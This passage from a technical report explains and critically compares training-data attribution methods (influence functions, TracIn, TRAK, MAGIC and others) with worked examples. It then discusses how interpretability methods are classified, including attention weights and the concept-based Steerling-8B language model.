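They also compared two classifiers for photographs of dogs and fish. The first was a support vector machine, an older kind of model, that compared raw pixels. Training images close to the test image had the most influence on it, and fish images mostly helped it recognise a fish. The second was a deep network with only its last layer retrained. Its predictions showed a much weaker link between pixel distance and influence, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs. How well resemblance predicts influence can therefore depend on the model.

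### Deriving the influence function

The direct way to measure a training example's influence on a prediction is to retrain the model without that example and see how the prediction changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for each of 50,000 examples would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate all these effects from a single trained model.

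Let L(z, θ) be the loss (the measure of error) on example z for weights θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise R. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the new weights θ_ε minimise

R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

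∇R(θ_ε) + ε · ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

If ε is small, the weights move only a short distance Δ = θ_ε − θ̂. Over a short distance, the gradient of R changes by roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes its curvature. This gives

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ was already the minimum. Solving for Δ gives −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). With ε = −1/n, and with the chain rule to convert a change in the weights into a change in some output F, the result is

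change in F when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L measures how the example's loss changes with the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where such a change barely raises the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇F then gives the effect of that change on the output being explained.

### The formula on three examples

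The two-weight regression is small enough that we can compare the formula with actual retraining. Let the loss be half the squared error, so that ∇L is the error (prediction minus label) times the input. For the three examples, nH is a table with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The output at (2, 1) is 2w₁ + w₂, so ∇F is (2, 1), which is the first row of that table. Therefore (1/n)∇FᵀH⁻¹ is (1, 0), and the estimated effect of removing an example is its error times its value of x₁.

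| Example removed | Error before removal | Estimated change | Actual change | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0), label 3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1 | 9 |
| B: (0, 1), label 1 | +1/3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C: (1, 1), label 5 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | 7 |

The formula puts the examples in the right order with the right signs, but the two non-zero changes are three times too small.

The effects also differ from the coefficients 1, 0, 1 found earlier, which describe how the prediction depends on each label. Raising A's label would raise the prediction, but so would removing A. Trained on B and C alone, the model would predict 4 for A, so A's label of 3 lowers the prediction. A neighbour search would rank C first, then A, then B, without showing that A and C push the prediction in opposite directions.

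### Why the estimate is three times too small

Removing a training example eliminates both its gradient and its contribution to the curvature H, which limits how far the other examples' gradients move the model's parameters. The formula accounts for the lost gradient but leaves H unchanged. This makes no difference for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, but it makes a large difference when one of only three examples is removed completely.

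For least squares, the correction is exact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, recall a result from the statistics of the 1970s:

actual change = estimated change / (1 − h)

Here h = xᵀ(nH)⁻¹x is the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction for that example changes when its label increases by one. All three examples have a leverage of 2/3, so the actual change is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 times the estimate.

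Leverages in a least-squares fit add up to the number of weights. With two weights and 1,000 examples, the average leverage would be 0.002, and the influence-function estimate of a leave-one-out effect would be off by about 0.2%. More generally, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) notes that leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as the number of examples grows. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, so this convergence isn't guaranteed for them.

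Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) build the correction into the estimate in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They tested it on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled ones came close to the results of retraining with almost no extra computation. Most of these regressions used internal features from fixed networks, so the results do not show that rescaling would work when the whole network is retrained.

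Here the error is the same for every example, so it doesn't change the ranking. When leverages differ, the example with the largest estimate may not have the largest effect, and Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression. Adding up estimates for a group introduces another error. If the training set contains two identical examples, each with a leverage of 0.4, their formula shows that removing both changes the output 2 · (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 6 times as much as removing one, because when only one is removed, the remaining copy limits the change.

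### Computing it for a network

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 15 billion for the image classifier with 124,098 parameters described earlier. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix. Software can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers with about as much computation as a gradient requires, and repeated multiplications give a good approximation of H⁻¹∇F. This approximation is computed once per output and then multiplied by the gradient of each training example.

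Their most useful demonstration is a logistic regression that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many other children. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, influence functions showed that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

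The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Both assumptions hold for this regression but rarely for a deep network. When Koh and Liang tried a small image network that met neither condition, they had to make the Hessian invertible by adding a constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. But the network had only 2,616 weights, and the retraining started from the trained weights instead of random ones.

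### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) avoids the Hessian by considering only the last layer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the conditions. Training must penalise large weights in the last layer, and it must end where the gradient is zero. The penalty's pull on the last layer then exactly balances the pull of the training examples, and the output for a new input can be written as a sum over those examples:

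f(x) = Σ_i α_i · (z_i · z)

Here z and z_i are the features that enter the last layer for the new input and for training example i. The product z_i · z measures how similar these features are, and α_i measures how strongly example i still influences the model.

In the regression, the inputs can serve as the internal features. If training adds w₁² + w₂² to the sum of squared errors, the weights become 2.25 and 1.25 and the prediction at (2, 1) becomes 5.75. The values of α are 0.75, −0.25 and 1.5, so A contributes 1.5, B −0.25 and C 4.5. These contributions add up to the prediction, but they are not leave-one-out effects. For example, retraining without C lowers the prediction by only 2.25, half of C's contribution, because the retrained model fits the labels of A and B less closely, which raises their combined contribution from 1.25 to 3.5.

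The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the training data. According to the survey, it is also more numerically stable than influence functions. However, the method treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it cannot show how an example shaped the internal features, which are most of what a deep network learns.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training process instead of asking what would happen without an example. Suppose the training algorithm takes a step on example z with step size η, changing the weights by −η∇L(z, θ). To a first approximation, the loss on a test example z′ then falls by η · ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ). If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from z also helps with z′. Their method, TracIn, adds up these products over checkpoints, which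 are copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_k η_k · ∇L(z′, θ_k) · ∇L(z, θ_k)

The same idea can be applied to the model's output instead of its loss. In the regression, suppose training starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.1. A first step on A raises the prediction at (2, 1) by 0.6. At the final weights, a step on A would lower it by about 0.07, because the model now overshoots A's label. The score for A therefore depends on which checkpoints were saved.

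TracIn needs no Hessian, but it needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint used. It also treats the rest of the training run as fixed when it measures an example's influence. Without that example, later steps would have started from different weights, and the model might have learned the same thing from other examples.

### Datamodels and TRAK

*Datamodels* (2022) measures the effect of removing data by retraining. The method trains many networks on random subsets of the training data and records each network's output on the same input. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. ContextCite does the same with the sentences of a prompt, but each of its data points requires one run of a trained model, whereas each data point in *Datamodels* requires a whole training run.

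On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the formula's predictions for new subsets corresponded almost perfectly with the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset. Averaging removes most of the random variation between training runs. A linear formula can thus describe how the training data affect a deep network's output on average, but fitting one this way takes far too much computation for a large model.

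*TRAK* (2023) tries to get similar results from a few trained models. It works in four steps:

- It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, in which each example is represented by its gradient.
- It compresses these gradients, which have one number per weight, into much shorter lists by random projection.
- It applies a leave-one-out formula to the resulting small model, whose Hessian is easy to invert.
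- It averages the results over several independently trained networks.

With k networks, N training examples and m outputs to explain, this takes k · (N + m) gradients. Averaging over checkpoints from one training run, instead of separate networks, takes less compute. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the first three steps mathematically. It finds that the leave-one-out formula causes almost no error, while the linear approximation causes a lot. The approximation still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones, though too much compression can prevent this. The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than examples, so they are at best a rough guide to deep networks.

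### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), described earlier for sentences in a prompt. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the version for training data. A researcher repeatedly removes a random selection of examples, say 1% of the training set, retrains the model each time and records its output. For each selection, the researcher also predicts the output by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

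A method can get a high LDS without accurately predicting the size of effects. Influence functions would score a perfect 1 on the three single removals in the regression, despite being wrong by a factor of three. Hu and colleagues also question the score's reliance on adding up the effects of individual examples. Random selections seldom contain both copies of a duplicated example or exactly the group with the largest joint effect. A method can therefore do well on the LDS and still fail to tell an auditor which 50 scans to remove.

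### Accuracy on deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the layers of another network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, these errors came from the first-order formula.

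Their results on ImageNet raised a different problem, because even the leave-one-out effects measured by retraining were noisy. If two training runs on the same data can differ more than runs with and without one photograph do, the measured effect of removing that photograph is weak evidence of its influence.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. The first arises because retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different solution, while the formula describes small movements away from the trained weights. The second arises because damping holds the weights near their old values. The third arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of further training. The other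 two are calculation errors, which come from the first-order approximation and the inexact inversion of the Hessian. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap on every task, while the calculation errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes the weights θ that minimise

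(1/N) Σ_i D(f(θ, x_i), f(θˢ, x_i)) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖² − (1/N) · L(z, θ)

where θˢ are the trained weights and D measures how far the output for a training example has moved from its current value. The last term removes example z, and the other two keep the model's outputs and weights close to what they were. In other words, the PBRF is the result of making the trained model forget one example while changing as little else as possible.

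This is a good defence of some uses. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples wants to know which ones are distorting the current model, and the PBRF fits that question reasonably well. The defence is much weaker for a publisher who wants to know whether a language model would have written a sentence without a certain book. A model trained from scratch without the book might have learned the sentence elsewhere, and the PBRF does not account for that.

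### Models with billions of parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Hessian would have a trillion entries, whereas the two tables have a million each.

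Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. This shows that the estimates approximate the PBRF as intended, but not that removing a highly ranked document would change what the model writes. The highly ranked documents are also hard to judge. According to a later summary in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Grosse and colleagues found that the scores depended largely on surface features of the text and less on its meaning, although larger models showed more abstract connections.

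Other tests have been less encouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of cases than from accurate calculation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of giving examples more weight or filtering them out.

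### Following the whole training run with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom obtained much better results by changing both the question and the calculation. Most earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Each model also depends on its random starting weights and the order of the data, and no attribution to data can predict the variation these cause. Ilyas and Engstrom hold both constant and ask how the output of one particular training run would have differed with other data.

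Once the randomness is fixed, training is a calculation that starts with the weight given to each example and ends with the output. MAGIC computes the exact gradient of the output with respect to the example weights. It works backwards from the last training step to the first, reloading the model's state at each step and recording how the examples used there affected the final output. It does not require training to have reached a minimum, and it does not invert a Hessian.

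In tests that removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Part of the difference may arise because TRAK averages over several models, while this test concerns a single training run. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS does not measure. Its accuracy declined as more data were removed, up to 20%, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the original training set.

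Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly rises with the number of outputs, while MAGIC repeats the whole calculation for each one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) studies how to recover the results for many outputs at once.

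MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must not change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a model often becomes smooth enough after a few hundred steps, so the calculation can start there, but it then leaves out the influence of the earliest training data. For language models, they attributed outputs only to fine-tuning data. Because MAGIC takes as much compute as several training runs for each output, it is unlikely to be used on the full training of a large commercial model.

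### Can these methods find where a model learned a fact?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often plant or remove known information instead and check whether the attribution finds it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Since the facts were new, the model could have learned them only from the planted documents. The researchers then varied how many documents stated each fact and measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top.

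With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK found almost none. Comparing internal features worked badly in every setting, so in this test similar features were a poor guide to where a fact came from. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words without using the model, did well throughout, partly because the planted facts contained distinctive names.

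Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the token's log-odds. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. Once the model has learned a fact well, it predicts the words that state the fact with high confidence, so those words add almost nothing to the document's average. Using log-odds instead, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of documents found from 1% to 100% in one of the hardest settings. Log-odds also made the attributions better at predicting the results of retraining on a separate set of facts.

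However, some of the decline with repetition may be correct. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one should change very little, so a method that estimates leave-one-out effects should give each document a low score. Leave-one-out scores were likewise zero for two articles containing the same answer. The test shows that such a method is poor at finding documents that state a repeated fact, but its estimates may still be accurate.

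Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. This let them focus on cases where the model learned the pattern or fact only when those sentences were present. They then ranked sentences by influence, measured as how much more each one supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

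For sentences such as "There are few cars", as opposed to "There are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples showed the pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was 30%, although many of the other examples contained related constructions, such as "the boy hurt his knee". BM25 found the right sentences for "himself" every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten examples mentioned both things the fact connects, such as a country and its capital.

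That low figure is hard to interpret because some of the sentences counted as misses may have helped the model learn the fact. Most of the other sentences mentioned one of the two, and Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed many such sentences before retraining. Removing all the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models apparently got many answers right through general associations instead of a particular statement, and there may be no small set of source documents to find for those facts.

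The task does not appear to be easier with larger models. In work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### What it takes to trust a traced example

An input's nearest neighbours in the training set help explain how a network represents that input, whereas training-data attribution explains how the data shaped an output. Most explanations of both kinds are local, meaning that they cover one input at a time. A training-data attribution is incomplete unless it specifies the change whose effect it predicts. For example, removing an example could mean making the trained model forget it, repeating the same training run without it, or averaging over new models trained without it. These can give different results, as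 the disagreement between influence functions and retraining shows.

All these methods require access to the training examples, or at least to those suspected of influencing the prediction. Neighbour search and representer points also require internal features, influence functions and TRAK require gradients, and TracIn requires both gradients and checkpoints. MAGIC requires replaying the entire training run. Datamodels can treat the network as a black box, but they require training it many times. An outside user of a commercial language model usually can't do any of this. They could search public text for passages similar to the model's answer, but a match would show only that the two texts are similar.

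The scores can predict the effect of removing a group only if the effects of its members roughly add up. That assumption is most doubtful for duplicated data, which is common on the web. People must also be able to tell what a returned example contributed. This is easy when the example has a misspelt label, but hard when it is an image of a dog that helped a network recognise fish.

Instance-based methods have a clear advantage over feature attributions because researchers can in principle retrain the model without the identified examples and check whether its output changes as predicted. The test should also remove an equal number of random examples and repeat the training with different random starts, since ordinary variation could otherwise look like an effect. An attribution is wrong if removing its top examples changes the output no more than removing random ones. For a neighbour search,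 this test shows only whether the neighbours were also influential.

Few people have the computing power to check attributions by retraining the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to do so. Without this check, a person can choose whichever attribution method gives the answer they prefer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could do this to support a claim about whose data influenced a model. Retraining may be worth the computation when payment or blame depends on the attribution.

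## Where do the three families overlap, and what do they leave out?

The names of the three families answer two different questions. "Built-in" describes when a model becomes interpretable, which is during its design and not through an analysis after training. "Feature-level" and "instance-based" describe what an explanation refers to. Asking the two questions separately gives a grid with four cells:

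| | Refers to features | Refers to examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | Neural additive models | ProtoPNet |
| Explained after training | Integrated gradients | Influence functions |

The three families group all built-in methods together but split post-hoc methods into feature-level and instance-based, so methods that give similar explanations can land in different families. Neural additive models, which are built-in, and integrated gradients, which is post-hoc, both assign each feature a contribution to one prediction. ProtoPNet is also built-in, but it points to training examples, as influence functions do. A researcher who looks for explanations by example only in the instance-based family would miss it.

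Even the grid leaves out some methods. Concept bottleneck models explain a prediction through named concepts, and weight-sparse transformers explain it through internal units and connections, so they don't fit in either column. The rows can also be hard to tell apart, as a dispute about attention weights shows.

### Are attention weights a built-in explanation?

An attention layer combines the words of a text by taking a weighted average:

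output = Σ_i a_i v_i

Here v_i represents word i, and the weights a_i add up to 1. The weights can look like importance scores because the model computes them itself and uses them in its prediction.

Suppose, for example, that a model rates restaurant reviews and represents each word by a single number: 2 for "fresh", 2 for "favourite" and 0 for "the". If their attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the output is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.6. Swapping the weights of "fresh" and "favourite" leaves the output at 1.6, so different weights can produce the same prediction. "The" also has the same weight as "favourite" but contributes nothing. Weights are even harder to interpret in real networks because earlier layers have usually mixed information between the words, so the numbers stored for "the" may partly describe its neighbours.

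Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. According to *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019), they tested whether attention weights correlate with gradient-based scores and whether only those weights lead to the predicted label. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion the same year by erasing parts of the network's internal representations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention is an explanation depends on how the term is defined, particularly on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible.

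Jain and Wallace's first test seems weak, since gradients are not a reliable standard either. The second is stronger, but it does not show that the actual weights played no part. In the example, the model got 1.2 of its 1.6 from "fresh", even though other weights would have produced the same total.

More recent results suggest that the answer varies between models. In the context-attribution tests described earlier, attention weights worked well for one language model but poorly for another, and AT2 had to learn from deletions how much to rely on each attention head. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but someone has to work out how to read them for each model. Built-in interpretability requires a part of the computation that people can read correctly, so attention weights are better treated as input for post-hoc explanations.

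### Built-in and post-hoc scores for the same texts

Lai and colleagues count attention weights as built-in explanations and compare built-in scores with post-hoc ones for the same predictions. Both kinds of score refer to words, so they belong in the same column of the grid, though in different rows.

Lai and colleagues trained five kinds of text classifier: two linear models (support vector machines, or SVMs), boosted decision trees, an older recurrent network with attention, and BERT, a transformer. The classifiers judged whether Yelp reviews were positive, whether single sentences were positive, and whether TripAdvisor-style reviews were genuine. For each text, Lai and colleagues made separate lists of the most important words according to the model's built-in scores, LIME and SHAP. The built-in scores were the weights for the SVMs, the improvement from splitting on a word for the trees,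 and the average attention for the two networks. They measured the similarity of two lists as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists.

For one Yelp review praising a burrito restaurant, the built-in top-ten lists for one SVM and for the trees share six words, a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. The SVM and BERT, whose list includes a full stop, share only "quick", a similarity of 1/19. With LIME, the SVM shares seven words with the trees and three with BERT. BERT's built-in and LIME lists, which are supposed to explain the same prediction, share only the word "enough".

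The SVMs and trees shared more important words with each other than with the networks, whichever method produced the lists. LIME's lists were more similar across models than those from the built-in scores, probably because LIME uses only a model's predictions and not its internal workings. Lists from different methods overlapped less for the recurrent network and BERT than for the simpler models, and often differed even on the single most important word. Two models that gave a text the same label did not always have more similar lists than two that gave it different labels.

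An auditor who compares models with LIME could overlook differences in how they work. Attention scores could instead exaggerate those differences, since some of the weight goes to words or punctuation with little effect on the prediction. Measuring how similar the lists are doesn't show which one is right.

The linear SVM comes closest to having a correct explanation, because its weights describe it completely, but LIME recovered only five of the top ten words for the burrito review. One likely cause is that the SVM gave only yes-or-no answers, so Lai and colleagues passed LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. LIME therefore had to approximate an abrupt decision instead of the smooth score behind it. The mismatch may come more from this set-up than from the method.

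### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a recent language model with about eight billion parameters, offers explanations that combine prompt tokens, concepts and training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Guide Labs built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. All the figures that follow are the company's own.

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It is trained on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced by a special mask, and it learns to fill in the missing tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them step by step.

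Concept labels did not exist for training data on this scale, so Guide Labs created them. One language model tagged about 44 million short passages, and the company merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". A second model then labelled the whole training text. Steerling learns to predict these labels. It also learns another set of concepts without labels, roughly three times as many.

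Just before choosing a token, the network holds a list of numbers h. Steerling writes this list as a sum:

h = Σ_i k_i K_i + Σ_j u_j U_j + ε

K_i is a learned vector for labelled concept i, and k_i is how active that concept is. U_j and u_j are the same for the unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The score of a possible next token y is h · W_y, where W_y is another learned vector, so labelled concept i contributes k_i (K_i · W_y). The contributions of all the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at each position.

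Steerling scores prompt tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. This matches the earlier proposal to blank out features during training so that the model learns to treat the baseline as missing information. An ordinary language model isn't trained to treat an all-zero vector this way.

But Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the effect of replacing a token with the mask, and integrated gradients does not measure that effect. In the risk-score example, removing the second symptom changed nothing, yet integrated gradients gave it a score of 1/3. The method also computes gradients at blends of the mask and the real token. Madsen and colleagues regard these blends as similar to the model's training inputs, but during training each token is either masked or intact.

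**Training data.** For a passage that Steerling has written, the system averages the model's internal features and searches for similar passages among about 11 billion from the training text. The search finds passages that resemble the output, but doesn't show whether they influenced it. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not estimate what would happen if a training passage were removed, because the calculation would be too large.

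The search is also less closely tied to Steerling than it appears. A different and much smaller model produced the stored descriptions of the training passages. A converter network learns to translate Steerling's internal features for a passage into the smaller model's description of the same passage. If the converter worked perfectly, the search would return what the smaller model would have found from the text alone. Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful by construction when it uses the same internal features as the prediction, but their system does not fully meet this condition.

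In a test that searched the index for 1,000 passages it already contained, 96.8% appeared among their own top ten results. This is a good test of the compressed index, but it doesn't test whether the results show where Steerling learned something.

Guide Labs' earlier *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) made a stronger claim, describing the search results as "specific training influences". In one example, the search matches a sentence identifying Barack Obama as the 44th president with pages about Abraham Lincoln. Those pages resemble the sentence, but the model is unlikely to have learned the fact from them. Madsen and colleagues mention an alternative, PRISM, which builds each prediction from prototypes tied to groups of training examples. It would belong with ProtoPNet in the grid, because it uses its examples to make the prediction.

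### Do the labelled concepts drive Steerling's output?

The most serious objection is that Steerling's labelled concepts may not be what produces its text. The exact sum doesn't rule this out, because Madsen and colleagues define the remainder ε as whatever the concepts miss, so the parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. The objection's force depends on how much of the score passes through the labelled concepts and whether their names are accurate.

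Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 0.876 of the total size of the contributions in the base model, but this figure includes concepts without a label fixed in advance. The figure would be the same if labelled concepts contributed 0.1 and unlabelled ones 0.776, in which case most of the explanation would consist of unlabelled concepts.

Labelled concepts can also leak, like the "black wing" score in a concept bottleneck model, so that their scores carry information their names don't describe. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels at least half the time during the main training run. They phased this out during a later stage of 150 billion tokens so that Steerling would learn to work with its own predictions. From then on, training could again push extra information into the concept scores. The overlap between labelled and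 unlabelled concepts also rose when the company trained the model to follow instructions, from 1.546 to 2.863 on a measure where lower is better.

The company checked whether the names make sense. A language model compared each concept's name with the tokens the concept promotes most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. Human raters saw lists of words typical of a concept and preferred the automatic name to names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). Both results support the names, but the human study tested the labelling of the data, not what Steerling computes.

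Interventions provide more direct evidence. Guide Labs tested 72 concepts by adding each concept's vector to Steerling's internal features and having a language model judge the resulting text. After the main training run, less common concepts often failed to respond, and roughly a third never became active however strong the signal. The company then trained the model to respond to such signals, and the average score for concept presence rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, with text quality at 1.06. Naming the concept in a prompt had earlier scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality.

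In another test, Guide Labs suppressed some concepts and copied in the concept activity from a refusal, which reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. This suggests that the concepts together can control the output. But a model that refused everything would score 0%, so judging the result also requires knowing how the model handles harmless requests. None of these interventions shows that a particular labelled concept caused a sentence the model wrote without intervention.

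Guide Labs has released the model, so outside researchers can test it more rigorously. They could look for passages where a concept contributes strongly even though people agree it is absent. They could also train a small version on shuffled concept labels. If the concept share stayed as high as before, a high share would be weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly.

### What does the design cost?

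Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, none of them recent. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10%, and note that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scores 61.8% with only about twice Steerling's computation, according to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a web summary of the technical report. The gap is larger between the versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling averages 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7% on six benchmarks.

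These comparisons do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data. Steerling's main training run included little mathematics and code, for instance. Guide Labs therefore trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale within that range.

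This is the company's best evidence, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness. In the smallest models, the module is far larger than the network it is attached to. This handicaps the small models, so models with the module appear to improve faster with size than they otherwise would. At Steerling's size, the module makes up about 4% of the parameters. Every developer who wanted their own list of concepts would also have to repeat the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens.

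### Explanations with no place in the division

Some methods look for concepts inside trained networks that were not designed around them. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's internal features. Suppose a network's last layer has two internal features, h₁ and h₂, and its output is simply h₁. If h₂ is high exactly when a picture contains stripes, a probe can detect stripes perfectly even though h₂ has no effect on the output. Another method, TCAV, tests whether a concept influences the prediction. Both methods are post-hoc, but their explanations refer to concepts instead of input features or examples.

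Sparse autoencoders are also post-hoc. They break a network's internal features into a larger set of simpler ones, which researchers then try to name. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that different random starts produce different sets of features, and that random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this criticism, but anyone using such a method can compare it with a random version.

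Other research attributes an output to the network's own parts, such as single units, attention heads or circuits. Zhang and colleagues call this component attribution. One method, causal tracing, runs a network on an intact input, then on a damaged one, and then on the damaged input with one component's original activity restored. If this brings back the original answer, the component probably carries information needed for that answer. The circuits found in weight-sparse transformers are also explanations of this kind, although the designers changed the training to make them easier to find.

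Counterfactual explanations could be classed as either feature-level or instance-based. The earlier counterfactual for a loan applicant changes a single feature, but it is also a complete example of an applicant the model would refuse.

Explanations that a model writes in words are the hardest to assign to one family, because the text can attribute the answer to anything, including a phrase in the prompt, a general principle or a supposedly remembered example. Madsen and colleagues note that training does not tie this text to the computation that produced the answer, so a convincing explanation may be invented. Feature-level methods can test part of such an explanation. AT2, for example, traced answers back to the reasoning that a model had written before them.

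### Rival classifications

Lai and colleagues mention three approaches to explanation: important features, informative training examples, and rules that imitate a complex model. This report's three families also leave out such rules, which are post-hoc but describe the model's general behaviour without pointing to parts of an input or to examples. Lai and colleagues don't list built-in interpretability as a separate approach, but use it to divide the methods for finding important features.

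Zhang and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal. They argue that separate research communities have produced different names for similar ideas, and that attribution to features, training data and components is really one problem. In each case, a method assigns scores to a set of things according to their part in one output. The same techniques appear in all three:

| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
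|---|---|---|---|
| Remove something | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Follow gradients | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

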